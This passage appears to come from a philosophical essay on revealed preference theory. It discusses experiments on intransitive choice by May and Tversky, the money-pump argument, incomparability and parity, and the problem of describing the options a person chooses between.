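In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that utility theory cannot represent people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately. He asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students chose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, and nobody made the reverse three choices. May explained this pattern by proposing that these students chose whichever partner was better in two of the three respects. X is more intelligent and richer than Y, Y is more intelligent and better-looking than Z, and Z is better-looking and richer than X.

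The explanation is plausible, but the 17 circles are weaker evidence than they seem. 39 students chose X over Y, 57 chose Y over Z, and 33 chose Z over X. If each student's three choices had been independent of one another, with those frequencies, about 19 students would have chosen in this circle and only one in the opposite circle. Each student also faced each pair only once, so we can't tell whether those who chose in a circle would do so again.

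Fifteen years later, Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for people who would repeatedly choose in a circle, and he had a particular rule in mind. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but does not trust small differences in test scores. If two applicants' IQs differ by more than three points, she hires the one with the higher IQ. Otherwise she hires the more experienced one. Three people apply, with IQs of 120, 122 and 124 and six, four and two years of experience, respectively. She chooses the first over the second and the second over the third, because the IQs in each pair are only two points apart. But the first and third are four points apart, so she chooses the third over the first.

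Tversky made up five gambles to produce the same pattern. The first gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, and each one after it gave a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize than the one before, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. He showed the prizes as numbers and the chances as sectors of a disc, so that small differences in probability were hard to see. He expected some people to choose the gamble with the larger prize when the two were neighbours in the series, and the one with the better chance when they were far apart.

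Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of the five gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. One student took the first gamble over the second 75% of the time, the second over the third 85%, the third over the fourth 80%, and the fourth over the fifth 85%. But this student also took the fifth over the first 85% of the time. The majority choices of six of the eight students formed a circle, and by Tversky's test the result was statistically significant for five of them.

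One student described the rule almost exactly in an interview afterwards, then said he did not think it would lead to intransitive choices. The others were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

Tversky selected both the gambles and the students to find out whether circular choices could occur reliably, and he did not claim that people usually choose in circles. The pattern was also less common when he changed the spacing of the gambles. He gave 36 other students a short version with three sets of gambles. Thirteen showed the pattern with the original set, six with a set that had larger differences in probability, and eight with a set that had smaller differences in prizes.

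### Circling and wavering

When someone faces the same pair of options repeatedly and doesn't always choose the same one, we have to decide what counts as their preference. Tversky counted a person as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. But by this definition, a person's preferences can be circular even if the person has a ranking of the options at every moment.

Suppose Ruth ranks the drinks coffee, tea, juice on a third of mornings. On another third she ranks them tea, juice, coffee, and on the rest juice, coffee, tea. She puts coffee above tea in the first and third of these orders, tea above juice in the first and second, and juice above coffee in the second and third. So she chooses coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee, each on two thirds of mornings, though her ranking on any one morning is not circular. The Marquis de Condorcet described the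 same effect in 1785 for three voters with these three orders.

In *Transitivity of preferences*, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober used this point to re-examine the evidence for circular choices. They give the example of a professor who always meets her student at the nearest of three places on campus, but seems to choose in a circle because she teaches in a different building each day. They asked whether any mixture of rankings could have produced the percentages, rather than whether the majorities form a circle.

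Any ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "coffee over tea", "tea over juice" and "juice over coffee". So however often Ruth changes her ranking, the percentages of the time she makes these three choices cannot add up to more than 200%. For the wavering Ruth they add up to exactly 200%. Some people exceed this limit even though their majority choices fit a ranking. Someone who takes coffee over tea and tea over juice 90% of the time, and juice over coffee 30% of the time, has majority choices that fit the ranking coffee, tea, juice. But the percentages add up to 210%, so no mixture of rankings could have produced these choices. With up to five options, percentages fit some mixture of rankings exactly when every group of three options stays within the 200% limit, both for the cycle of choices and for its reverse.

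Tversky's student with the striking percentages comes out at 215% on the first, third and fifth gambles. That is over the limit, but with only 20 offers of each pair, chance could easily account for the excess. May's students come out at 208%, which chance could also explain in a group of 62. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already corrected Tversky's test in 1985 and found that only one of his circles was statistically significant, even by his own majority standard. *Transitivity of preferences* also covers 107 sets of group data from other studies. Twelve were outside the limits, four of them significantly, which is no more than expected by chance.

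A person can pass this test and still have circular preferences. Someone who flips a coin for each choice passes easily, with a total of 150%, and so does someone who goes round the circle one way on half of mornings and the other way on the rest. Looking at all three choices from the same sitting is a better check, because Ruth, who wavers, never chooses in a circle within one morning, while someone with settled circular preferences always does.

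Later work has mostly made Tversky's circular choices look rarer. According to *Risky decision making*, several attempts to repeat his experiment did not reproduce his pattern. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that researchers looking for the brain activity behind intransitive preferences had identified intransitive people with an index that was not based on any model of choice. Brown and colleagues reclassified the participants using the majority test and the mixture test.

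*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of people with damage to the front of the brain, shows why it is useful to distinguish circular choices from wavering. Participants chose up to 15 times between each pair of five items. The patients' choices were unstable, but a changing ranking could explain them. An observer who had counted only circular choices might have concluded that the injury had destroyed the patients' ability to rank things.

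The options can also be abstract, as well as drinks or gambles. In *Measuring Value Choices*, Jacoby (2011) studied five political values: freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality. In a 2006 survey of 1,000 American adults, respondents saw all ten possible groups of three values and put each group in order by picking the most and least important. Each pair of values appeared in three groups, so Jacoby counted a respondent as choosing one value over another if they put it higher at least twice. Of the 812 people who answered everything, about 70% made choices that formed a ranking. In a similar survey the year before, almost 88% did.

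People answering at random would produce a ranking much less often than that, so most respondents evidently had some order in mind. The other 30% are harder to interpret. Nobody in the 2006 survey gave the same answer all three times for all ten pairs, so many of the circles may come from hesitation between values that matter about equally. The method also makes circles harder to find, since a respondent can't go in a circle within a single group of three. These are also stated preferences, which may differ from what people would actually give up for freedom or equality.

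### The money pump

A well-known argument that there is something wrong with circular choices, however rare they are, is the *money pump*, which goes back to Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes in 1955. Suppose Ruth values juice above coffee, tea above juice, and coffee above tea. She has a cup of coffee, and she pays a waiter a penny to exchange it for juice, another penny to exchange the juice for tea, and a third to exchange the tea for coffee. She now has the coffee she started with and is three pence poorer, and the waiter can begin again.

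The argument needs five premises:

1. Ruth's choices are circular, and they stay that way while she trades.
2. If she values one drink above another, she would still take it if it cost a penny more.
3. She treats every offer as a separate choice between two drinks, whatever she has already given up and whatever the waiter may offer next.
4. By her own standards, coffee with three pence less is worse than coffee.
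5. It is irrational to choose in a way that leads to such a loss when one could have avoided it.

The first premise excludes people who waver. If Ruth's ranking changes from day to day, she may also pay three times and end up with coffee, but each time she pays for the drink she likes best that day, so her loss is an ordinary cost of changing her mind. The second premise fails if her preferences are so slight that she wouldn't pay even a penny to satisfy them.

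Most of the debate is about the third premise. Ruth might foresee the result of the exchanges and refuse the first one. But the waiter can exploit her even if she thinks ahead, using a scheme of a kind that Johan Gustafsson discusses in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose the waiter tells her his plan in advance. She can pay him a penny now to let her keep her coffee. Otherwise he will offer her tea for it and, if she refuses, juice, and then he will go. Ruth works backwards. At the last offer she would take the juice, since she values it above coffee. So if she refused the tea, she would end up with juice, and she values tea above juice. She would therefore take the tea. So she now has to choose between tea and coffee with a penny less, and she pays because she prefers the coffee even with a penny less. Yet she could have kept her coffee for nothing by refusing both exchanges.

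She could save her penny by planning to refuse every offer and sticking to the plan, as the philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice* suggests. To carry out the plan, she must keep her coffee when the waiter offers her juice. By the choice definition, she then does not value juice above coffee in those circumstances, so her choices no longer form a circle.

The argument may also matter little in practice. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, point out that there is little evidence of people losing wealth, health or happiness through incoherent choices. A defender can answer that the pump is meant to expose a fault in Ruth's preferences, whether or not anybody exploits it. But it doesn't show which of her three choices she should change. Even if the argument shows that she would be wise to change one, the choice definition still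 correctly describes what she values until she does.

### When the record hides a tie

So far, Ruth has always taken one drink because she valued it more. But if an experimenter insists on an answer, she will also take one when she doesn't care which she gets. Tversky did not let his students say that two gambles were equally good, and most experiments on transitivity don't allow that answer either. *Transitivity of preferences* points out that some of Tversky's gambles were so similar that the students could plausibly have been indifferent between them.

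Forced choice can therefore turn ties into circular choices. If Ruth likes coffee, tea and juice equally and picks at random when offered each pair once, there is a one-in-four chance that her three choices will form a circle. By the bare choice definition, she then values each drink above one of the others, even though she has no preference among them.

We can detect a tie by adding a small bonus to one option. If Ruth values coffee and tea equally, adding a penny to either drink should make her choose that one. If she takes the coffee even when the penny comes with the tea, she was not indifferent. Over repeated offers, an indifferent person might take each drink half the time without a bonus, and take the one with the penny every time.

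### Options that are neither better nor equal

The bonus does not always settle the matter. Suppose Ruth has two job offers, one teaching music in Leeds and one as a cook on a research ship, and she values neither above the other. The school then raises its offer by £100 a year. She would certainly take the better-paid teaching job over the original one, but she is no nearer to deciding between teaching and the ship. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*:

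1. Ruth values neither teaching nor the ship above the other.
2. She values teaching with the extra £100 above teaching without it.
3. She does not value teaching with the extra £100 above the ship.
4. If she valued teaching and the ship equally, she would value teaching with the extra £100 above the ship.
5. So she does not value teaching and the ship equally.

If this is right, the two jobs are incomparable for her, and her preferences are incomplete. Here too, forced choice can create a circle. Suppose she picks at random whenever the ship is one of the options. One time in four, she will choose the original teaching job over the ship and the ship over the better-paid teaching job. Since she also chooses the better-paid teaching job over the original, her choices then form a circular triad.

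The weak point of the argument is the third premise. Ruth may not know how much she would enjoy life at sea, and £100 does not reduce that uncertainty. She may value one job more, or value both exactly equally, and not have worked out which is true. Her preferences could then be complete even though she is uncertain about them.

Anderson (2016), in *Practical Reason and the Economic Account of Choice*, defends comparability, the claim that people can always either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. Many arguments for incomparability assume that we must first judge how valuable things are and then compare them. Anderson instead treats preference as basic and derives value from it. He accepts that this does not answer the small-improvement argument, which seems to show that treating cases like Ruth's as indifference can defeat a person's own purposes. If she swaps the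 better-paid teaching job for the ship, and then the ship for the original teaching job, she has given up £100 a year for nothing. Anderson argues that one can meet this difficulty and keep comparability, though he allows that people can also refuse to compare.

Someone who accepts incomparability can protect Ruth with a rule such as "never accept something worse than an option you have already given up". But then her choice depends on what she turned down earlier, so an observer needs to know her history as well as the two jobs in front of her.

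Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed in 2006 that choices can reveal whether an agent is indifferent or undecided between two options, provided that she may accept more than one option from a menu. Suppose she accepts both x and y when offered the pair. If she is indifferent, she should treat them alike when either is offered with a third option. If she treats them differently, she is undecided between them. Schenone's traveller chooses Amsterdam over Brussels but not over Korea, and so is undecided in this sense between Korea and Brussels.

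To allow for such cases, Eliaz and Ok replaced the weak axiom of revealed preference with a weaker condition. Roughly, an agent must accept an option on a menu if her choices never show it to be worse than any option she does accept from that menu. This keeps value tied to choices but uses more information than the choice definition does, so an observer who sees only which job Ruth takes can't apply it.

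The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks the small-improvement argument has been misread. In her view, two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, a fourth relation she calls *parity*. Many people would say that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other. They would say the same if Mozart had been slightly more creative, so the two are not equal. Chang then considers a very bad painter who is plainly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him, and who improves in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. She argues that a small step in a single respect cannot turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart.

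A critic can reply that many small steps may together make a difference that no single step makes, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Whoever is right, the choice definition does not help decide between parity and incomparability, since in both cases a person may take either option and ignore a small bonus.

Chang also holds that we always compare things in some respect, which she calls a *covering value*. Walasek and Brown use this idea to argue, as McCulloch did, that there is no common scale. They describe a university choosing between a candidate who has published more influential research and one whom students rate higher as a teacher, at 7 out of 10 against 4. The university can compare them as researchers or as teachers. But Walasek and Brown think there is no further quantity, such as "academic quality", by which it could judge whether the lead in research outweighs the lead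 in teaching.

On this account, the university can pick one covering value and ignore the other, or count how many covering values favour each candidate. May's 17 students seem to have counted, and with three options counting can produce a circle. Changing the covering value from one offer to the next could also produce one. The account explains circles without assuming that anyone is confused, but it does not establish that no common scale exists, which Walasek and Brown acknowledge is hard to prove. A committee that regularly accepted a little less research for much better teaching would be making the trade-off that Walasek and Brown consider impossible.

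A more radical objection is that a choice may show nothing about a person's values. In *A short dialogue on comparability of values*, one speaker says that we can always compare a person's values by asking the person to choose. The other asks if one mile is heavier than one hour. The question is nonsense, but a person given two buttons, one labelled "one mile is heavier than one hour" and the other labelled with the reverse, could still press one. If choosing alone proved that people value one thing above another, pressing a button would prove that they have opinions about the weight of an hour.

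One reply in the discussion below the dialogue is that preferences show up in actions meant to change the world, and that pressing either of these buttons has the same effect. A defender of the choice definition can use this reply, because the definition's options are things the agent gets. A person who presses the first button gets neither a mile nor an hour, so the press is at most a choice between two buttons.

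Ruth's jobs are different, since she really will end up in a classroom or on a ship. But if she decides by tossing a coin, we learn as little about what she values from her choice as we learn about weight from the button. We could find out with the waiter's penny or by repeating the offer, but a career may be offered only once.

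## What counts as the option chosen

At a buffet, Sam can take a spoonful of green paste or a slice of cucumber. He eats the paste, thinking it is avocado, but it is wasabi. If his options count as wasabi and cucumber, the choice definition implies that he values a spoonful of wasabi above a slice of cucumber. That is a poor guide to what Sam will choose, because he will take the cucumber if he gets the same offer again.

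We get a more sensible result if we describe the options as avocado and cucumber, as Sam did. But we can't find this description just by watching him, because someone who loved wasabi and recognised it would have reached for the same spoon. An observer sees only a hand moving towards a spoon, and has to decide what x and y are before recording the movement as a choice of x over y.

### The argument from belief

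Alexander Rosenberg, Daniel Hausman and other philosophers of economics have used this difficulty to argue that a preference cannot be the same thing as a choice. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, illustrates the argument with two diners. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he believes that Vesuvio is closed, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent also goes to Bella Napoli, because he prefers it and believes that both are open. The argument is:

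1. What people choose depends on their beliefs as well as their preferences.
2. So people with opposite preferences can make the same choice, as Tony and Vincent do.
3. If a preference were just a choice, people who made the same choice would have the same preference.
4. So a preference is not just a choice.

One could deny that Tony and Vincent made the same choice. They walked into the same restaurant, but Tony thought it was the only one he could go to, so as he saw it, he turned nothing down. Under the choice definition, we would then attribute no preference to Tony, which is better than attributing the wrong one. But an observer in the street could no longer tell which options either man was choosing from.

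Some arithmetic shows how little a single choice reveals. Suppose Sam goes by expected utility, as Ruth did with her lottery ticket, and that he gives a probability of p to the paste being avocado. He takes the paste if

p × (utility of avocado) + (1 − p) × (utility of wasabi) > utility of cucumber.

Here are three people who would all take it:

| Probability of avocado | Avocado | Wasabi | Cucumber | Expected utility of the paste |
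|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | −20 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 50% | 20 | −5 | 5 | 7.5 |

The person in the top row hates wasabi and is nearly sure the paste is avocado. The second person loves wasabi and is nearly sure the paste is wasabi. The last person has no idea what the paste is, but likes avocado enough to take the risk. Only the second person ranks wasabi above cucumber.

If we already knew the utilities in the top row, we could infer from the choice that this person was more than 83% sure of getting avocado. If we already knew how sure the person was, we could infer something about the utilities. But we can't infer either from the choice alone. Guala thinks this circularity defeats any attempt to define both beliefs and preferences by behaviour.

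### Can more choices break the circle?

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices among gambles, if the choices are numerous and consistent enough. For example, we could let Sam choose between a bet that pays £10 if the paste is avocado and one that pays £10 if he draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If he switches from the first bet to the second when the number of red balls passes 90, he is 90% sure the paste is avocado. His taste in food makes no difference, because both prizes are the same.

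But the method assumes that £10 is worth the same to Sam whether the paste is wasabi or avocado. It also relies on assumptions about his other beliefs, namely that he believes what we tell him about the urn and expects us to pay.

*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, a chapter on how economists should treat errors, contains a harder case. After six heads in a row, a man chooses to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he chooses the reverse. The chapter explains this by the gambler's fallacy: he thinks a run is likely to end, and he prefers blueberries. But he might instead enjoy betting on a change, in which case we learn nothing about which berries he prefers. His choices would also fit a man who thinks runs tend to continue and who prefers huckleberries.

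Offering the person a bowl of each kind of berry would show which kind he likes, provided he can tell them apart. More choices narrow down the possible combinations of belief and preference, but an observer can use them only by assuming that the person understands at least some of the offers.

### Coffee before a meeting

People who know exactly what they are getting can still seem inconsistent if an observer describes their options too roughly. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, uses her own breakfast as an example. With both coffee and tea in the house on both days, she drinks coffee one morning because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and thinks coffee would make her more nervous.

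If her options are just "coffee" and "tea", she has valued each above the other and so, by transitivity, values coffee above itself. She is not indifferent either, because she would have made the same choices even if she had needed to look for the drink she wanted. This small inconvenience serves the same purpose as the penny the waiter added to one of Ruth's drinks.

Strictly, the choice definition avoids a contradiction here, because it relates two options at a particular time and in particular circumstances. Thoma values coffee above tea on the first morning and tea above coffee on the second. But if we leave it there, her choice on one morning tells us nothing about any other. To learn something general, we have to say what was different about the second morning, and we can do this by putting the meeting into the options:

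- On a day without a meeting, she takes coffee over tea.
- On a day with a meeting, she takes tea over coffee.

There are now four options, and a single ranking can include all of them. Six rankings fit her two choices, because we can't tell from them how coffee on a quiet day compares with tea before a meeting.

The meeting is probably not the only thing that matters. Thoma adds the quality of the coffee and tea in the house, how much milk is left, whether she is in a hurry, and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker. Ten such features, each present or absent, would make 2,048 options across 1,024 kinds of morning, which would take almost three years to experience at one a day.

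The chooser and the observer may also notice different features of the options. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and picks A. The observer concludes that this person prefers A as a candidate, but the person never read the files and just likes to take the top one. The economist Marek Hudík argues that nobody can describe a choice problem objectively, because every description involves interpretation.

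Some descriptions of the option chosen are better than others. Suppose a person picks candidate A, whose file is on top. If we then put B's file on top and the person picks B, "the top file" was a better description of the first choice than "candidate A". But we would only try this if it had occurred to us that the order might matter.

### The last apple and Maurice's holidays

Some relevant features of an option depend on what else is on the menu. Erna, the dinner guest who would not take the last piece of fruit, is adapted from an example Sen published in 1993. If we count "the last piece of fruit" and "an apple that leaves an orange for someone else" as different options, her choices don't violate his condition α, because the option she would take from the larger menu is not on the smaller one.

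Sen concluded that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent from the choices alone, because we also need to know what she is trying to do. A guest who refuses an apple from one bowl and takes one from another is behaving oddly if she only wants fruit, but consistently if she also wants to be polite.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome used a similar example to raise a problem about transitivity. Maurice can spend his holiday climbing in the Alps, visiting Rome or staying at home. Climbing frightens him, so he chooses Rome over the Alps. Sightseeing bores him, so he chooses home over Rome. But he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing, so he chooses the Alps over home. Turning down the Alps for Rome doesn't seem cowardly to him, because he can attribute it to an interest in culture.

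His choices form a circle if "home" is one option. But Maurice sees two ways of staying at home, one of them cowardly. If we separate them, his choices fit this ranking:

1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. The Alps
4. Home, having turned down the Alps

This seems to describe Maurice better than the circle does. He has not lost track of his preferences, and he can explain all three choices.

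### When no option comes up twice

The trouble is that we can do the same for anyone. Suppose Ruth chooses coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee, and can't give a reason. We could still count tea offered with coffee as one option and tea offered with juice as another. If we do this for each drink, there are six options, and each appears in only one of her choices.

Transitivity applies only when two choices have an option in common, as "coffee over tea" and "tea over juice" do if tea is a single option. With six separate options, Ruth's three choices share none, so they can't violate transitivity. There are 720 ways to rank six options, and 90 of them agree with her choices. Exactly 90 would agree with any of the eight patterns of choice among the three drinks, including the one where she takes coffee over juice and her choices fit an ordinary ranking of the drinks. Saying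 that her preferences are transitive would therefore rule out nothing she could do.

Even if we ignore the menu, it can be unclear what option someone chose. In *Objects of revealed preference*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2019) considers someone who takes an apple over a banana. Perhaps this person likes apples more, or wants to leave the banana for Schwarz, or prefers whatever is on the left. We could avoid deciding in advance what people care about if we described the option in every detail, down to its being a Monday afternoon in Paris. But nobody would ever face exactly that option again, so we could not use the choice to predict another one.

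According to Schwarz, economists usually avoid this problem by restricting what people can care about. They describe options as bundles of goods, so a shopper can prefer apples to bananas but cannot care what is left for other people. The options then recur often enough to test, but the resulting utility function can misrepresent someone who does care about others. Even then, Thoma notes, an economist who models a choice between apples and oranges has to include the season and whatever else the shopper is buying, or the choices will soon look inconsistent.

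As a practical compromise, Thoma's flatmate can include the meeting in his description, leave out the colour of the mug, and check how well he predicts her breakfasts. If she has tea before each of the next ten meetings and coffee on most other days, his description is good enough, though he may still be wrong when she has a sore throat. He is assuming that her choice is always the same on mornings with a meeting and always the same on mornings without one, which is false but close to the truth.

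This compromise doesn't help us decide whether someone's choices are really circular. Two people can make the same seemingly circular choices when only one of them, like Maurice, has a reason to distinguish two versions of an option. If we choose a description only because it makes their choices consistent, we will treat both people alike.

### Differences that could justify a preference

Broome's remedy is to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that would make it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise, we must treat them as the same, and the person is rationally required to be indifferent between them.

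Under this rule, Maurice's two ways of staying at home are different outcomes if it is reasonable to care about having been a coward. But it is hard to see what good reason anyone could have to prefer juice offered alongside tea to juice offered alongside coffee. So Ruth's juice is a single option, and her choices are circular after all, which means transitivity can again rule them out.

But an observer who applies the rule has to judge what could justify a preference, which is a judgement of value. The observer can still let Maurice decide how bad cowardice is, because the rule doesn't require a judgement about which holiday is best. But suppose Ruth sincerely believes that juice offered with coffee has been insulted, and she wants to make it up to the juice. We should distinguish the two juices if we go by what matters to her, but probably not if we go by what could reasonably matter. The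 choice definition was attractive partly because an observer could use it without approving or disapproving of anyone's reasons, which isn't possible under Broome's rule.

Broome accepts this consequence and uses it against followers of David Hume who hold that preferences must be consistent but that no single preference is rational or irrational in itself. In his view, the demand for consistency is empty unless some preferences between outcomes are irrational in themselves.

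We could try to avoid such judgements by distinguishing two outcomes only if the person prefers one to the other. If Maurice is indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, they count as one option and his preferences are circular again. If he prefers the first, his preferences aren't circular. This rule requires no judgement about his reasons, but we need to know which of the two he prefers, and we can't easily learn that from his choices.

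The reason is that nobody can offer him a choice between staying at home having turned down Rome and staying at home having turned down the Alps. If he stays at home, he has turned down whatever else was available. We could let him choose which trip we will offer him as an alternative to staying at home, and he might ask for Rome and then stay at home. But by asking for Rome he would already have avoided the Alps, which might seem just as cowardly to him, so the offer would change the options it was meant to compare.

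If we asked Maurice, he would probably say that he would rather stay at home without being a coward, and we would have little reason to doubt him. But we would then be relying on a stated preference where the definition was supposed to rely on choice.

### Describing options by the agent's beliefs

A different rule aims to keep both the observer's values and the agent's motives out of the description. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that the argument from belief leaves the behavioural account of preference standing. It shows only that people who hold this account must accept a "limited mentalism" about options, which means that they have to take some of the agent's beliefs into account. Her proposal has two conditions:

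- The description of the options should be consistent with what the agent believes about the available actions and their consequences, provided that these beliefs are consistent with one another.
- The description should include a feature that the agent perceives whenever believing it present, rather than absent, would lead the agent to choose differently in some situation.

The first condition rules out describing Sam's paste as wasabi. The second requires the description of Thoma's breakfast to include the meeting and to omit the mug if the mug never affects what she drinks. If we describe the options this way, we can still say that preferring one to the other is just choosing it. Thoma says the beliefs involved can be simple. We don't have to suppose that anyone has a belief about a morning in all its detail.

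Schwarz doubts that the first condition is strict enough. Suppose you know that one cup contains water and the other petrol, but you are wrong about which is which, and you pick up the petrol. It would be absurd to conclude that you prefer petrol. Yet that conclusion follows if your options are described as "taking a cup of water" and "taking a cup of petrol", which seems consistent with your beliefs, since you do believe that you have these options. The description also has to match each cup with what you think it contains. A better description is that you chose, say, the cup on the left, believing it to be water.

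Schwarz also points out that belief comes in degrees. If you suspect that an apple is made of wax, whether you take it depends on how strong your suspicion is and how much you would mind getting a wax one. In Savage's theory, the option is a gamble that gives you an apple if the thing is an apple and a piece of wax if it isn't. The description of your action must therefore fit both possibilities, as "taking the thing that looks like an apple" does. "Taking an apple" won't do, because it rules out the wax. He thinks there may be no description that fits everything you consider possible. If you give some tiny probability to your arms having just become paralysed, you can't be certain of taking anything.

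The second condition runs into trouble with features that concern what else is on the menu. Whether Ruth takes the tea, the coffee or the juice depends on which other drink is on offer. If we include the other drink in the description of each option, we again have six options and no way to violate transitivity. If we exclude features that concern only what else is on the menu, transitivity again constrains choices, but we can no longer distinguish Maurice's two ways of staying at home. To treat him differently from Ruth, we have to know that cowardice matters to him, and we can't learn that from his three choices because they follow the same pattern as hers.

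### Preferences under another name

The most direct objection to Thoma's proposal is about why her second condition picks out the right features. An obvious explanation is that a feature changes what people choose when they care about it. Someone has tea before a meeting because she wants to be calm, and the colour of the mug makes no difference because she doesn't care about it, at least when choosing a drink. If this is right, the condition includes the same features we would include if we described the options by her preferences, and only the labels would differ.

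A behaviourist can reply that we don't need to know what someone cares about to discover which features make a difference. Thoma's flatmate can tell her that the meeting is on or off and see what she drinks in each case. He would find that the meeting matters without knowing whether she wants to be calm or is afraid of spilling coffee on her notes, so this is a good reply to the charge that the proposal is circular.

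It doesn't fully answer the objection. If the two methods always pick out the same features, the success of one is no reason to think there are no preferences behind the choices. The flatmate also has to decide which features to test. He tests the meeting first, rather than the phase of the moon, because he knows what people tend to care about. In principle he could test everything, but he would never finish, and he would have to hold all the other relevant features constant during each test.

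Guala has a more general objection to including beliefs in the description. He calls it "eminently sensible and scientifically correct" to treat the agent's beliefs as part of the background against which a preference shows itself in choice, but he thinks this defeats the purpose of behaviourism, which was to get rid of psychological concepts. If a behaviourist may talk about what Tony believes, it is unclear what was wrong with talking about what Tony wants.

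The behaviourist's best answer is to be a behaviourist only about preference, not about the mind in general. On Thoma's account, the aim is to avoid taking a view about what motivates choice, because people act from habit, impulse, duty and careful thought, and the same theory has been useful for rats and pigeons. Beliefs about the options are also often easier to establish than motives. For example, a supermarket shopper has usually read the label, so an economist can assume this with little risk.

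This answer works for economists who want to leave motives out of their models, but it doesn't let us infer value from behaviour alone, as originally hoped. We can ask Sam what he thinks the green paste is, but his answer is evidence of his belief only if he wants to tell us the truth, which is a fact about his preferences. In practice we guess both his beliefs and his preferences, and correct our guesses as we learn more. That is a reasonable way to understand someone, but it involves interpreting many choices together, and the definition was supposed to apply to each choice by itself.

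### Which cup did Ruth choose?

Samuelson's theory avoided most of these problems by assuming the shopper knew exactly what she was buying. The choice definition can make this assumption explicit by saying that an agent values x above y if and only if she takes x when she believes she can have exactly one of them. On this definition, Sam values avocado above cucumber, even though no avocado was within reach. When the agent is unsure what she will get, x and y have to be gambles.

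Ruth took the cup of coffee, but it was also the hotter of the two cups and the nearer to her hand. The waiter can offer her the choice again after letting the coffee cool and putting it on the far side of the table. If she still takes it, neither the heat nor the position accounts for her choice, and "coffee" is a better description of what she chose. One pairwise choice can therefore help settle how to describe the options in another.

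But the waiter came up with heat and position himself, and he assumes that Ruth can tell which cup holds the coffee. He also has to treat the cold cup on the far side as the same option as the hot one beside her, or her second choice would have no bearing on her first. Ruth's choices can give him reasons to revise these assumptions, but he has to make some of them before he can record even one choice.

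## Whether values cause choices or follow from them

If the waiter asks why Ruth took the coffee, the ordinary answer is that she values it more than tea. Under the choice definition, this seems to mean only that she takes coffee because she takes coffee.

### Three readings of the definition

Because the definition has the form "if and only if", it tells us that valuing coffee above tea and taking the coffee always go together. It does not tell us why. There are at least three possible reasons:

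- *The pattern reading*, a form of behaviourism: valuing coffee above tea is a pattern in a person's choices, and nothing more.
- *The disposition reading*: valuing coffee above tea is a standing tendency to take coffee when the alternative is tea. A person has this tendency even when asleep, just as a dry sugar lump is soluble.
- *The test reading*, a form of mentalism: valuing coffee above tea is a state of mind that exists apart from any choice, and offering the two drinks is a way of testing for it.

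We could define temperature in the same way, by saying that a room is warmer than 20 degrees if and only if the mercury in its thermometer is above the 20 mark. Someone who accepts this definition could think that "temperature" is just a name for the height of the mercury, or that it is the room's tendency to push mercury up, or that it is the motion of the air molecules, which makes the mercury expand. To find out whether heat moves the mercury or the mercury warms the room, we would have to light a fire in one room and push the mercury up by hand in another, because the definition doesn't imply what would happen in either case.

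Only the test reading allows a choice to be misleading, just as a thermometer in direct sunlight overstates the air temperature. On the pattern reading, there is no value apart from the choices for them to misrepresent. So someone who favours the test reading can't treat the definition as true by stipulation. They can still use choices to pick out what they mean by "value", namely whatever state normally leads people to take one thing over another.

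All three readings have supporters. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman quotes the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who wrote in 2008 that in the standard approach "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous". That is close to the pattern reading. Hausman's own view is a version of the test reading: he thinks preferences are subjective states that, together with beliefs, cause choices.

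The pattern and disposition readings are harder to tell apart. The philosopher Christopher Clarke holds that when an economist says someone prefers x to y, this just means that the person would choose x in certain circumstances in which y is available. If the pattern includes choices that people would make but never actually make, it is hard to distinguish from a disposition.

### Three customers with the same choices

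Suppose that whenever a waiter offers Ruth, Omar and Lena a choice between two drinks, they all take coffee over tea, tea over juice, and coffee over juice. They arrive at these choices in different ways.

Ruth has a stored evaluation of each drink, which we can represent as 8 for coffee, 5 for tea and 2 for juice. She compares the two drinks on offer and takes the one she rates higher. Omar has a card that lists which drink to take from each of the three pairs, and he follows it. Lena tossed a coin the first time she faced each pair and has repeated that choice ever since. She had a one-in-eight chance of ending up with exactly these choices.

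By the choice definition, all three value coffee above tea and tea above juice. The waiter could never tell them apart just by recording their choices, however long he did it. But he can also change something and see what happens.

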